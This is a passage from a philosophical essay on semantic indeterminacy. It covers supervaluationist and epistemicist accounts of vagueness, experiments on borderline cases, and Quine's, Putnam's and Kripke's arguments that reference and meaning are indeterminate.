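- a sentence that has a truth value keeps it when people make their language more precise;
- every partial precisification can be extended to a completely exact one;
- a sentence without a truth value could become true or become false.

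The third condition is the easiest to doubt, because nobody could hold a completely exact version of English in mind. Fine replies that speakers grasp the exact versions as a group. In the same way, someone can understand what a precise shade of red is without being able to specify one.

### How "tall" compares with "mass"

Field's definition of truth for sentences about Newtonian mass has the same form as Fine's for vague sentences, but it uses the two quantities that "mass" partially denoted instead of the eleven cut-offs. It produces the same surprising results. For example, "Momentum is mass times velocity, or mass is the same in all frames" is true whichever quantity "mass" stands for, although neither half has a truth value. Field regards ordinary vagueness as a special case of indeterminacy of reference.

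Like "mass", a vague word must keep the same candidate throughout a sentence. Readers can easily give an ambiguous word a different meaning each time it occurs, as with "bank" in David Lewis's example, "Scrooge walked along the bank on his way to the bank". Fine compares an ambiguous sentence to several pictures laid over one another, and a vague sentence to an unfinished picture with marginal notes on how to complete it.

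Since "mass" creates no slippery slope, many philosophers deny that it is vague. Weatherson's *Vagueness as Indeterminacy* recommends treating vagueness as indeterminacy, partly because a slippery slope is an unreliable sign of vagueness. Having one child counts as having few for an academic, but having five does not. The boundary seems vague, yet nobody feels compelled to agree that if two children are few, three are too. Whether or not "mass" is called vague, the facts about its use are compatible with more than one candidate, as is also true of "tall", and Fine's method applies to both.

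### The cost of equating truth with supertruth

People normally treat "Ana is tall" and "it is true that Ana is tall" as interchangeable. In *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*, Roberts explains why supervaluationists who identify truth with supertruth cannot. If Ana is a borderline case, they accept that she is tall or not tall, but hold that neither "Ana is tall" nor "Ana is not tall" is true. If each sentence were equivalent to the statement that it is true, one of them would have to be true.

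The supervaluationist must also restrict proof by cases. Suppose "definitely tall" means tall on every admissible cut-off. Whenever "Ana is tall" is supertrue, so is "Ana is definitely tall", and the same goes for "not tall" and "definitely not tall". So "Ana is definitely tall or definitely not tall" follows from "Ana is tall" and also from "Ana is not tall". But it does not follow from "Ana is tall or not tall", because if Ana is a borderline case, that premise is supertrue and the conclusion is false.

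Roberts recommends giving up only the claim that a sentence is neither true nor false when the precisifications disagree. That claim causes the trouble, and the solution to the sorites doesn't need it. The solution does need the principle that a sentence is false if it is false on every precisification. Williamson had considered this change and argued that it would turn supervaluationism into the view that vagueness is ignorance, which Roberts denies. Fine has since replaced the 1975 account with one on which vagueness always concerns a range of cases.

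### Higher-order vagueness

The example of Ana assumed that the admissible cut-offs run from exactly 175 to exactly 185 cm, but the use of "tall" fixes those limits no more precisely than it fixes a single cut-off. Braun and Sider point out in *Vague So Untrue* that in a row of colour patches running gradually from red to pink, the last clearly red patch is no easier to find than the last red one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness.

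The method can be applied again to vagueness in the range of admissible cut-offs. Suppose that 174 to 186, 175 to 185 and 176 to 184 cm are equally good choices for that range, and that Ben is 185 cm tall. If the range ends at 185, Ben is tall on every cut-off and so definitely tall. If it ends at 186, he falls short of one cut-off and is a borderline case. There is then no fact about whether he is definitely tall. The choice of these three ranges is no more exact than the choice of a single range, so Fine allows for sets of ranges, sets of those sets, and so on without end.

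Crispin Wright and some others think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Diana Raffman, who has studied how speakers use vague words, notes that people do not talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people seldom repeat "million" or "know" either, because the results are confusing, though meaningful. Their reply is convincing, since "borderline" behaves like any other vague word and can be used in a sorites argument. Field thinks that many actual people are neither definitely rich, definitely not rich, nor definitely borderline.

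"Mass" has no comparable second layer. Physicists can state exactly what proper mass and relativistic mass are, and no series of intermediate quantities connects them.

### Williamson's unknown boundary

Williamson's epistemicism avoids these complications. If "tall" has a single hidden cut-off in each context, "Ana is tall" is either true or false, and the ordinary principles of truth and logic hold. Vague concepts then have settled contents, so they are not examples of local indeterminacy.

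On Williamson's account, nobody can find the cut-off because knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose the cut-off is exactly 180 cm, Ana just reaches it, and someone believes that she is tall. The belief is true only by luck, because a tiny difference in how people use the word "tall" would have put the cut-off just above her height. So no one can know that a person this close to the cut-off is tall. The cut-off also depends on the habits of a great many speakers, which makes its location about as hard to predict as the weather in the distant future.

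This explains why we would be ignorant of a boundary if there were one, but it gives much less reason to believe that there is one. *Indeterminacy as Indecision* (MacFarlane 2020) compares "tall" with "at least as tall as the Empire State Building". A person can understand the longer phrase without knowing the limit in metres, but the building's height explains why the limit is where it is. Nothing similar explains where the limit for "tall" would be, and MacFarlane says that epistemicists tend not to offer an explanation.

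Ordinary conversation also suggests that something other than ignorance is involved. In *Vagueness Without Ignorance*, Dorr imagines someone who can see only that a glass is between 60% and 70% full. If a friend who cannot see the glass asks whether it is at least 65% full, "I don't know" is the right answer. If the friend asks whether it is pretty full, the same answer would be misleading, because it would suggest that the speaker cannot see the glass well. "Sort of" or "about two-thirds" would be better. Epistemicists could say that people treat the two questions differently because they don't realize that "pretty full" has a hidden boundary, but this implies that competent speakers are wrong about an expression they use without difficulty.

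Epistemicists can respond that if an old man bets, for each day of his life, that he did not become old on that day, he must lose one of the bets. He should therefore admit a small chance, for each day, that he became old on that day. Supervaluationists can agree that one of the bets loses, because that is true on every precisification of "old". It doesn't follow that any particular bet definitely loses, so the argument doesn't favor the epistemicist's belief in a hidden boundary.

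### Field's reply to the argument that every question has an answer

Williamson also has an argument that seems to rule out indeterminacy of any kind. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field states it for Joe, whose finances make him a borderline case of "rich":

1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is rich, and if he is not rich, it is a determinate fact that he is not.
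3. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich.

A similar argument would show that there was always a fact about whether people before Newton meant mass or weight by "heavier than".

Field accepts the first premise and rejects the second. "It is a determinate fact that Joe is rich" is a stronger statement than "Joe is rich", and in a borderline case the stronger statement is false. Suppose Ana is tall on some cut-offs for "tall" but not on others, so that she is neither definitely tall nor definitely not tall. On a cut-off of 178 cm she is tall but not definitely tall, so the first half of the corresponding premise is false. On a cut-off of 183 cm she is not tall, but she is not definitely not tall either, so the second half is false. One half or the other is false on every cut-off, so the premise as a whole is false.

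Field is not satisfied with this defence, because it explains determinacy in terms of admissible precisifications. An admissible precisification of "rich" includes everyone who is determinately rich and excludes everyone who is determinately not rich, so the explanation is circular. He describes how a person who regards a question as indeterminate would think about it, rather than trying to define determinacy.

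Someone who knows little about Sam's finances might give a probability of 20% to his being determinately rich, 30% to his being determinately not rich and 50% to his being a borderline case. On Field's model, her degree of belief that Sam is rich is 0.2 and her degree of belief that he is not rich is 0.3. These add up to only 0.5, although she is certain that he is rich or not rich. If she were sure that Sam was a borderline case, both would be zero. By contrast, a person who is merely ignorant of how a fair coin has landed believes in heads and in tails to degree 0.5 each, which adds up to 1.

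The model shows that a person can accept classical logic and still treat an indeterminate question differently from an unanswered one, which Williamson's argument seemed to rule out. An epistemicist could still object that a rational person's degrees of belief should always add up to 1. The model removes an obstacle to believing in indeterminacy but does not prove that any particular question is indeterminate.

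### Different views of truth with the same candidates

Braun and Sider agree with Fine that "tall" has many candidate meanings. They think a sentence must have a unique meaning to be true or false, so they deny that vague sentences are ever strictly true. Even "zero piled stones are a heap" is not false on their view, and "if five piled stones are a heap, then five piled stones are a heap" is not true. They call the view semantic nihilism.

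The philosophers who deny that vague sentences are true have to explain why people get on so well without speaking the truth. They answer that a vague sentence can be approximately true, meaning true on every legitimate way of giving it an exact meaning. Speakers usually ignore the differences between these exact meanings, which is harmless because they seldom matter. In a borderline case, the sentence is true on some exact meanings and false on others, so speakers notice the vagueness and hold back.

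Approximate truth has the same structure as supertruth, so the disagreement is about whether a sentence that is true on every candidate is therefore true. This affects Field's appeal to the truth of Newton's balance readings, which Braun and Sider would count as approximately true at best. They could still distinguish "mass" from "phlogiston", since the readings are true on some candidates for "mass".

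People do not seem to need a shared exact meaning to converse with vague words. MacFarlane describes a chemist who tells her assistant that some of the tall test tubes contain hydrofluoric acid. The tubes in front of them range from 10 to 25 cm. If only tubes of at least 24 cm count as tall, her remark rules out the acid being only in a 22 cm tube, but if 21 cm is enough, it does not. The assistant understands her without knowing which threshold she means. MacFarlane concludes that an utterance like hers expresses a state of mind that is partly a belief about the tubes and partly a plan about where to draw the line, so on this account indeterminacy is more like indecision than lack of information.

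Hannes Leitgeb's *Ramsification and Semantic Indeterminacy* proposes Ramsey semantics, which starts from the same admissible interpretations as Fine's account but keeps the principle that every sentence is true or false. It also assumes that one admissible interpretation fixes the truth values of all sentences, although neither the way people use words nor anything else in the world determines which one. In Leitgeb's main example, the theory of real numbers, mathematicians define square roots only for non-negative numbers. "2 is the square root of −4" is then true or false, but no fact about usage or numbers determines which. Likewise, Ana would be either tall or not tall, but nothing would determine which.

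Leitgeb thereby keeps the connection between "Ana is tall" and "it is true that Ana is tall", along with proof by cases and the rest of classical reasoning. But on his view "truth may outrun the facts", which some readers will find as hard to accept as Williamson's hidden boundary. Unlike Williamson, though, Leitgeb does not think that the facts about usage single out one boundary. He agrees with Fine, Braun and Sider that the facts leave several candidates for what "tall" means, and disagrees with them only about truth. So the case for local indeterminacy can hold even if supervaluationists are wrong to identify truth with supertruth.

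### Experiments on borderline cases

In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier tested how people respond to borderline cases. They showed 76 people a picture of five men of different heights and asked whether various sentences about each man were true or false. The man of middle height was 5 feet 11 inches (about 180 cm). About 45% said it was false that he was tall, and 67% said it was false that he was not tall. The figures total more than 100%, so at least 12% of the participants must have rejected both descriptions. This fits the view that sentences about borderline cases can lack a truth value, which Alxatib and Pelletier take their evidence to support.

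About 45% of the participants also said it was true that the man was "tall and not tall", which is harder for Fine's account to explain because that description is false on every cut-off. David Ripley found something similar in 2011 with pictures of a circle and a square. People were more willing to agree that the circle both was and wasn't near the square when the shapes were a moderate distance apart than when they touched or were far apart.

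Some philosophers have suggested reversing Fine's rule, so that a sentence is true if at least one precisification makes it true. "Ana is tall" and "Ana is not tall" would then both be true, but "Ana is tall and not tall" would still be false, because no single cut-off makes it true. Alxatib and Pelletier propose combining the two rules with an account of how people interpret what others say. People may well hear "tall and not tall" as meaning that the man is in between, and if so, their agreement is little evidence that the sentence is literally true.

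Experiments have not settled the dispute with epistemicism. In *On the psychology of vague predicates* (1999), Bonini, Osherson, Williamson and colleagues found that people leave a gap between the heights at which they would call a man tall and those at which they would call him not tall. They explained this as caution about an unknown boundary. Alxatib and Pelletier argue that the same results partly support truth-value gaps. A person who thinks there is no boundary and a person who is afraid of misplacing it will both avoid the middle of the range.

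Other studies have measured how far people agree about what falls under a concept. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) collected judgements about the similarity and features of things that common words refer to. They estimated that at least ten to thirty versions of each concept exist in the population, even for common nouns. They also found that people tend to assume, wrongly, that others share their concepts.

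Disagreement between people does not show that any one person's concept is indeterminate. If the population contained thirty groups, each with an exact concept, Marti and colleagues would have found the same variety. The results matter more to the view that a public word gets its meaning from the habits of everyone who uses it. On that view, widespread differences make it less likely that those habits converge on a single boundary.

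Changes in one person's judgements are more relevant. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) had students judge whether each item on a list belonged to a category, such as fish or fruit, and repeated the task about a month later. For items that were neither typical of a category nor clearly outside it, the students often disagreed with one another and changed their own answers. Their answers matched their own earlier ones considerably more than they matched other people's, so some of the disagreement reflected lasting differences between individuals. Bellezza (1984) found a similar contrast when he asked people to list examples of categories twice, a week apart. Consistency was 0.69 within individuals and 0.44 between them.

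Hampton's *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* reanalysed the 1978 data and found that the chance of a "yes" rose with an item's typicality along a smooth threshold curve. Unfamiliar items and items merely associated with a category departed from the curve, so some of the unstable answers may have come from ordinary ignorance about an item.

Raffman's experiments on colour avoid that difficulty, because the participants could see everything relevant. She and two psychologists showed people a series of patches that changed gradually from one colour to another. Once people had switched from "blue" to "green", they went on calling patches green when they moved back along the series, including some they had earlier called blue. Their answers about the same patch therefore depended on which patches they had just seen. Contextualists take this as evidence that the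 boundary of a vague word moves with the situation. Usage also varies across topics. *Centroid analysis* (2026) cites work by Johns on the writing of 500 Reddit users, which found that the same person uses words with somewhat different meanings in different discussions.

A person who gives inconsistent answers might still have an exact concept that she applies unreliably. In Égré's model, people perceive heights with some random error and compare the result with a personal standard. A person with a fixed standard of 180 cm would then sometimes call a man of 179 cm tall and sometimes not. To find out whether she has such a standard, an experimenter would have to separate errors in perceiving the man's height from variation in the standard itself, for instance by telling her the exact height. If she still gave different answers, misperception would not explain them, though an epistemicist could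 reply that she was guessing about a boundary she did not know.

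## Quine's thesis that all content is indeterminate

Experiments on "tall" assume that the word applies to people and test only where it stops applying. Quine argued that the facts about how people speak don't determine even what kind of thing a word applies to, and that for many sentences they also don't determine what the whole sentence means. He first argued for this by imagining a linguist. Later arguments, including one of his own, use different reasoning to reach equally sweeping conclusions.

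### Radical translation and "gavagai"

In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. She has no interpreter, so she can rely only on what she sees the speakers do and hears them say. Quine calls her task radical translation. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and she writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

To test the guess, she asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether speakers agree. She must first work out which replies mean yes and no, and gestures are an unreliable guide. If the replies are "Evet" and "Yok", she can repeat a speaker's own remarks back to him. People tend to agree with what they have just said, so the reply she usually gets probably means yes.

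Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the class of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it, paired with the class that would prompt him to dissent. The stimulations are patterns of light reaching the eye rather than rabbits, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer. "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning, and the linguist can test this like any other hypothesis.

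But so far she has translated only a one-word sentence, not the term in it. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are its undetached parts (those still attached to it) and a brief temporal stage of it. A speaker would therefore assent on exactly the same occasions whether the term applied to rabbits, their parts or their stages. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a rabbit part and a rabbit stage.

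The linguist might point to a rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that. If the answer is yes, "gavagai" seems not to refer to rabbit parts, since an ear and a foot are different parts. But she can ask the question only if she has already translated some local expression as "is the same as", and under a different translation of that expression, the answer is compatible with parts again. Quine makes this point about rabbit stages, and it also applies to parts.

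| "Gavagai" applies to | The other expression means | Ear and foot of one rabbit | Ears of two rabbits | One rabbit, morning and evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits | is the same as | Yes | No | Yes |
| Undetached rabbit parts | belongs to the same animal as | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rabbit stages | is a stage of the same animal as | Yes | No | Yes |

All three translations predict the same answers. The linguist can treat number words similarly, so that the phrase she first took to mean "two rabbits" means "rabbit parts from two animals". She will still choose "rabbit", because she assumes that short words usually stand for conspicuous whole things. Quine thinks this is a sensible working rule but denies that it is a law of how people speak.

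### Incompatible translations of whole sentences

The example of "gavagai" supports the indeterminacy of reference, the thesis that there is no fact about what a term applies to. It does not show that the meaning of the whole sentence "Gavagai" is indeterminate, because under all three translations speakers use the sentence to report that a rabbit is present. Quine also held a stronger thesis, the indeterminacy of translation. According to this thesis, two complete translation manuals could each fit everything that speakers are disposed to say, yet translate the same foreign sentence into English sentences that are not even loosely equivalent. One translation might be true and the other false.

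Quine's reason is that the linguist can check very few of her translations independently. She can match sentences like "Gavagai" by their stimulus meanings. She can identify a word for "not", because adding it turns a sentence that people accept into one that they reject, and she can find "and" and "or" by similar tests. She can also recognize sentences that speakers accept or reject whatever happens. She builds all her other translations by dividing sentences into words and guessing at English equivalents. Quine calls these guesses analytical hypotheses. He expects that other sets of guesses would fit the checkable sentences equally well but yield different translations of the rest.

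The best candidates for indeterminacy are theoretical sentences, such as "Neutrinos lack mass", which no single observation prompts anyone to accept. Quine held that we test such sentences against the evidence together, not one at a time. *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* explains that he thought two accounts of the universe could differ in their geometry but fit all possible evidence equally well, because they also differed, in a way that compensated, about how bodies shrink and stretch as they move. A translator might then be able to attribute either account to a foreign physicist.

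Quine argues that even someone who has spoken both languages from childhood can't settle which translation is right, because a second bilingual could match the sentences differently and still speak each language exactly as the first does. The two would disagree only when they translated. Quine was attacking the idea that a sentence and its translation express one shared meaning, and in a later remark quoted in *On How to Avoid the Indeterminacy of Translation*, he called the notion of propositions as sentence meanings "untenable".

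Quine never produced a pair of rival translation manuals. He explained that each known language has only one established system of translation, and that devising a second would mean redoing all the work. This explanation is fair, but the stronger thesis still depends on an expectation that such manuals exist. The case for the indeterminacy of reference is better because there is a way to construct the rival manuals.

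### The permutation argument

In later work, Quine and the philosopher Donald Davidson relied on a construction that *Reassessing Referential Indeterminacy* (Nimtz, 2005) describes as almost mechanical. It starts with an ordinary interpretation of a language and assigns each object a different object as its proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of the object it originally named, and each predicate applies to the proxies of the objects it originally applied to.

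Suppose there are only three people, Ida, Leo and Mara, and Ida and Leo are asleep. Let Leo be Ida's proxy, Mara be Leo's and Ida be Mara's. On the shuffled interpretation, each name refers to the proxy of its usual bearer, so "Ida" refers to Leo, "Leo" to Mara and "Mara" to Ida. The predicate "is asleep" applies to the proxies of the people who are asleep, Leo and Mara.

| Sentence | Usual interpretation | Shuffled interpretation | Truth value on both |
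|---|---|---|---|
| Ida is asleep | Ida is one of Ida and Leo | Leo is one of Leo and Mara | True |
| Leo is asleep | Leo is one of Ida and Leo | Mara is one of Leo and Mara | True |
| Mara is asleep | Mara is one of Ida and Leo | Ida is one of Leo and Mara | False |
| Exactly two people are asleep | Ida and Leo | Leo and Mara | True |

The same reasoning works for any number of objects. Let f(x) be the proxy of x, and let no two objects share a proxy. If a name normally refers to a and a predicate normally applies to the members of a class F, the shuffled name refers to f(a) and the shuffled predicate applies to the proxies of the members of F. Then f(a) is one of those proxies exactly when a is a member of F, so every simple sentence keeps its truth value. For a relation such as "loves", both members of each pair are replaced by their proxies. Sentences built with "not" and "and" also keep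 their truth values, because these words work as before, and so do sentences with "someone" and "everyone", because the shuffle only rearranges the same people.

A good interpretation must get right when a sentence would be true, as well as whether it is actually true. Nimtz notes that the construction can do this if the shuffle is repeated for every possible situation. If Ida wakes up, for example, "is asleep" no longer applies to Leo on the shuffled interpretation, so "Ida is asleep" becomes false on both interpretations. Williams (2005), in *The Inscrutability of Reference*, proves the result for much richer languages, with tenses, words for possibility and words that depend on context.

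If the names are shuffled, "is asleep" must be reinterpreted too. The choices for different words therefore depend on one another, which makes this a case of correlated indeterminacy. The argument also differs from the "gavagai" example. Every object has exactly one proxy, so words such as "same" and "two" need no new translation. A rabbit has many parts, so a one-to-one shuffle cannot take each rabbit to all of its parts.

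The permutation argument leaves reference completely unsettled but doesn't change the conditions under which any sentence is true, so it doesn't support the indeterminacy of translation. Williams also points out that the argument assumes an interpretation has to match only the facts about when sentences are true. If it were also a fact that "Ida is asleep" expresses a proposition with Ida herself as a constituent, the shuffled interpretation would get that fact wrong. But anyone who claims this has to explain what makes Ida, and not Leo, the constituent.

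### Putnam's argument from models

Hilary Putnam drew a similar conclusion from a theorem of mathematical logic. A model of a theory is a collection of objects and an interpretation of the theory's words that together make all its sentences true. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem states that if a theory in standard logic has any model, it has a countable one, whose objects can be listed as first, second, third and so on. Set theory contains a proof that the real numbers cannot be listed this way, but by the theorem it too has a countable model. Thoralf Skolem explained why this is not a contradiction. In the countable model, "cannot be listed" means only that the model contains no such list, and one may still exist outside it.

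The axioms of set theory therefore do not settle what "set" means. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, considers two other things that might. One is everything our theories imply, including all of science. The other is measurement, and he generously supposes that people know the value of every measurable quantity at every point of space and time with rational coordinates. He shows that unintended models can satisfy both the theories and the measurements.

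Unlike the interpretations in the permutation argument, some of these models differ in which sentences are true. One such sentence is "V = L", according to which every set can be built up by a certain procedure. The logician Kurt Gödel proved that it is consistent with the usual axioms if they are themselves consistent, though he came to think it was false. Putnam proves that a model in which "V = L" is true can contain all the numbers needed to record every measurement correctly. If only theory and measurement fix the intended interpretation, and mathematicians never adopt an axiom that decides the matter, "V = L" has no determinate truth value.

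Putnam's reasoning also explains why he thought that an ideal theory could not be false. If a theory passes every test, some interpretation makes it true and agrees with all the measurements, and nothing in the theory or the measurements shows that this interpretation is wrong. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The incoherence of metaphysical realism*, Putnam held that an appeal to causation does not tie words to particular things, because causation is just another relation whose name is open to interpretation. Lewis replied that some classes of things are natural and others arbitrary, which favours some interpretations over others. Putnam concluded that we should explain understanding in terms of proof and verification, not a grasp of one intended model.

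### Kripke's "quus"

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) presents a challenge about the future use of a word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains it with the sum 68 + 57. Suppose someone who has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 is asked for this sum. She answers "125", but a sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant quus, a function that gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. To use the word as she did before, the sceptic says, she should answer "5".

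Her past answers fit both functions, so the sceptic asks for some other fact that shows she meant plus. If she remembers a rule, such as an instruction to count out both numbers together, the sceptic can reinterpret its words. A mental image or a special feeling doesn't determine an answer for numbers she has never considered. She may be disposed to answer "125", but she has no disposition to give the sum of numbers too long for her to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from addition only for those numbers. A disposition also seems to determine only what she will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" determines what she ought to say.

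Quine counts only public behaviour as relevant to what a speaker means, but Kripke's sceptic lets her appeal to anything in her mind or her past, with perfect memory. The sceptic's rival interpretations also give an ordinary sentence different truth values, since "68 plus 57 is 125" is true if she means plus and false if she means quus. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it the case that she means anything by "plus", rather than that the word has several equally good meanings. Kripke thought this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and proposed, on Wittgenstein's behalf, an account of how people can properly talk about meaning without such facts.

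Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, treats "quus" as a small-scale problem, alongside slight differences in what people would count as a reindeer, and contrasts such problems with the large-scale indeterminacy Quine had in mind. This classification works for someone who only adds small numbers, but plus and quus give different answers for infinitely many pairs of numbers, so they differ much more than two nearby cut-offs for "tall" do.

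### The two premises

Nimtz reduces the argument of Quine and Davidson to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Facts of a certain kind, and no others, determine what words refer to.
2. For every language, those facts are compatible with indefinitely many radically different interpretations.
3. So every language has indefinitely many radically different interpretations that are all equally correct.

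For Quine and Davidson, the facts in question concern how speakers behave and would behave, including what causes their responses. Putnam's argument has the same form, but it uses facts about theory and measurement. Kripke's sceptic admits nearly every fact about a person. The more kinds of fact a philosopher admits in the first premise, the harder it is to establish the second. Someone who thinks that no other facts determine facts about meaning can reject the first premise.

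Quine's thesis does not depend on vagueness. Nimtz points out that it is supposed to hold even for a language in which every word is perfectly precise, and that it extends from words to the thoughts they express.

Without the first premise, the argument would show only that evidence cannot reveal the right interpretation. Quine accepted that evidence can leave a question in physics open even though it has an answer, and he called this underdetermination rather than indeterminacy. According to *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, his test was whether the complete physical facts would settle the question. They would settle which of two rival theories in physics is true but, he thought, not which of two translation manuals is right.

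That essay also corrects a common summary of Quine, that there are no facts about what words denote. If a word denotes rabbits, this depends partly on the facts, because if they had been different the word might have denoted trees or not existed. Quine claims that no fact favours the account on which it denotes rabbits over a rival account that fits all the same facts. The essay then argues that he could not know that the choice between two biological theories has an answer, while the choice between two translation manuals has none, without accepting a distinction he rejected, between sentences that are true by meaning alone and sentences that depend on how the world is.

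### Taking the home language at face value

Quine applied the thesis to our own language as well as foreign ones. We normally translate a neighbour's English by repeating her words, so that her "rabbit" is our "rabbit". Quine says that with enough ingenuity we could use a different translation manual and attribute bizarre beliefs to her without contradicting anything she is disposed to say, and she could do the same to us. It seems to follow that there is no fact about what our own word "rabbit" refers to, but Quine insists that it refers to rabbits.

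George (2014), in *Quine's Indeterminacy*, argues that these claims are consistent. When Quine says what a neighbour's word refers to, he is proposing a translation of it into his own language, not reporting a hidden relation between her word and certain animals. If several translations work equally well, no further fact makes one of them correct. Quine doesn't need to translate his own words while he is using them. He can say that "rabbit" refers to rabbits because he takes his home language at face value, and he regarded reference within it as "unproblematic but trivial". Anyone who seriously questions what his words refer to must do so in some language and take the words of that language at face value.

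This lets Quine say something true about his own words, but it doesn't single out one interpretation of them. The permutation argument also applies to the sentence "'Rabbit' refers to rabbits", which stays true on every shuffled interpretation if we reinterpret "refers" along with everything else. Nimtz therefore says that theories on which such trivialities are the only facts about reference sidestep the problem of indeterminacy. Quine's answer shows how someone who accepts the thesis can go on speaking, but it doesn't settle whether the thesis defeats itself.

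Some philosophers object that each of us knows from the first-person point of view that by "rabbit" we mean rabbits, not rabbit parts. Quine would not count this private knowledge as evidence, because he held that language is a social skill and that everything relevant to meaning must be publicly observable.

### Doubts about the evidence

That restriction has attracted much of the criticism. Yoes reports the complaint that indeterminacy is hardly surprising once one assumes behaviourism, the view that only observable behaviour counts. Physicists accept unobservable things when a good theory needs them, so linguists might treat meanings likewise. Quine's reply to the bilingual case suggests how he would answer someone who looked for meanings in the brain. He allows that each bilingual's translations may be "in his nerves" but adds that another person's nerves could support different ones.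 This shows that behaviour doesn't determine what is in the brain, but what is in the brain could still bear on meaning.

George thinks the trouble starts earlier, with the notion of assent. Quine needs assent to be observable, so he can't define it as inner agreement. He once suggested identifying it with activity in the muscles, including those used in speech, but people can seldom observe each other's muscle fibres in conversation. Without a definition that meets his own standards, Quine has not said exactly what a translation manual must fit.

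Bostrom makes a similar but broader complaint. Quine claims that he has described all the relevant evidence and that rival translation manuals fit it, and the second claim can be no more precise than the first. Quine sometimes judges manuals by how well they promote smooth conversation and successful negotiation. Bostrom imagines a program that translates German perfectly except that it adds "It is not the case that" before every sentence. The program would be very useful, since a secretary could delete the extra words, but every translation it produced would contradict the original. Usefulness is therefore the wrong test of a manual. Bostrom concludes that indeterminacy is a matter of degree and that there is probably not very much of it.

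A more direct challenge to the second premise is to find sentences that the rival interpretations get wrong. Williams reports several such attempts against "gavagai". Gareth Evans asked what "white" applies to if "rabbit" applies to undetached rabbit parts. If it applies to white things, a brown rabbit with a white foot makes "There is a white rabbit" true, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, the interpretation gets "white house" wrong. If it applies to parts of any white thing, the brown rabbit makes the sentence true again, because the parts of its foot are parts of a white thing. Jerry Fodor added that a rabbit's ear is part of a rabbit and also part of an ear, so "Something is both a rabbit and an ear" may come out true.

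Williams tries to put Quine's case in its best form by writing out full semantic rules for the rival interpretations. Under his rules for rabbit stages, "A rabbit was running and is now sitting still" is true if a present rabbit stage is sitting still and is linked in the right way to an earlier stage that was running. His rules for point-sized rabbit parts make truth depend on places as well as times. The rules cover a large fragment of English, but he doubts that anyone could prove that these interpretations agree on every sentence, as the permutation argument proves for the interpretations it uses. Williams's rival interpretations also require the world to contain rabbit stages and arbitrary rabbit parts, which some metaphysicians deny.

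Nimtz challenges the permutation argument on grounds that he thinks Quine and Davidson must accept. People say "It's raining" or "A tiger!" in response to their surroundings, and often to one region of them, such as the one the tiger occupies. He argues that an interpretation on which "tiger" refers to something elsewhere, or to a sequence of numbers, doesn't fit this fact about use. Quine could answer that, on the shuffled interpretation, "A tiger!" is still true in the same situations and prompted by the same sights. To exclude the remote candidates, Nimtz needs the further principle that a word used in response to a region refers to something in that region. This principle is plausible, but the behaviour alone doesn't establish it.

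Some rivals remain even with that principle. A tiger's surface and its centre of gravity are always where the tiger is, and each tiger has only one of each, so either can serve as a proxy. Nimtz also argues that a word's referents should all be of one kind, which rules out a mixture of whiskers and noses but not the class of tiger surfaces.

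## How the two kinds differ

Some of the candidate referents in these arguments are much stranger than others. A tiger and its surface are always in the same place, whereas the permutation argument lets "London" refer to Sydney. In *The price of inscrutability*, Williams (2008) counts only cases like "London" as extreme. He classes Quine's rabbits, rabbit parts and rabbit stages as moderate, along with "Kilimanjaro", which may be unsettled between many slightly different masses of rock. But in *Vagueness and Second-Level Indeterminacy*, Eklund describes Quine's rival interpretations as radically different. If philosophers can classify the same example either way, local and global indeterminacy may differ only in degree.

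### How Lewis separates moderate from radical

Lewis's distinction is part of his account of how new words get their referents. A detective describes what Jack the Ripper did, and thereby gives the name to whoever did those things. He can do this because the rest of his language already has fairly settled meanings. If nobody fits the description exactly, the name goes to whoever comes closest. If two people come about equally close and nobody does better, Lewis holds that the name refers equally to both. He gives "mass" as an example. Its rival interpretations are similar because both quantities nearly fit the same description, and because the interpretations agree about nearly every other word.

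Putnam's paradox arises when someone tries to give the whole vocabulary its meaning at once by description, which leaves no older language in which to state the description. Lewis observes that almost any world contains countless arrangements of things that would make almost any theory true, so the interpretations that make a theory true can differ on every word.

Williams's discussion of understanding suggests a way to measure what rival interpretations have in common. Suppose that to understand "Kilimanjaro" a person needs a true belief about what it refers to. She can believe that it refers to a mountain-like mass of rock in Africa, which is true of every candidate. Williams points out that if the indeterminacy were extreme, a description that fitted every candidate would have to fit every object. So candidates are close together to the extent that something informative is true of them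 all. Both candidates for "mass" are quantities that a balance measures correctly for a body at rest. All of Quine's candidates for "rabbit" are made of rabbit and are found only where rabbits are. They share less than the candidates for "Kilimanjaro" do, but much more than London shares with Sydney. This may be why philosophers disagree about how to classify "rabbit".

### Eklund's four sources of indeterminacy

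Eklund (2008), in *Deconstructing Ontological Vagueness*, sorts cases by the reason why a word lacks a settled referent:

- "Mass" got its referent from a false theory, and the world contains no single quantity that fits it.
- People can define a word only in part, as with Fine's predicate "nice". Its rules leave out 13, 14 and 15, and since each of these may be in or out, eight different classes of whole numbers fit the rules.
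- "Bald" is vague, and it is also unclear where its borderline cases begin. "Mass" and "nice" have no such higher-order vagueness.
- "Rabbit", if Quine is right, is indeterminate because none of the facts that fix reference distinguish rabbits from their parts or stages.

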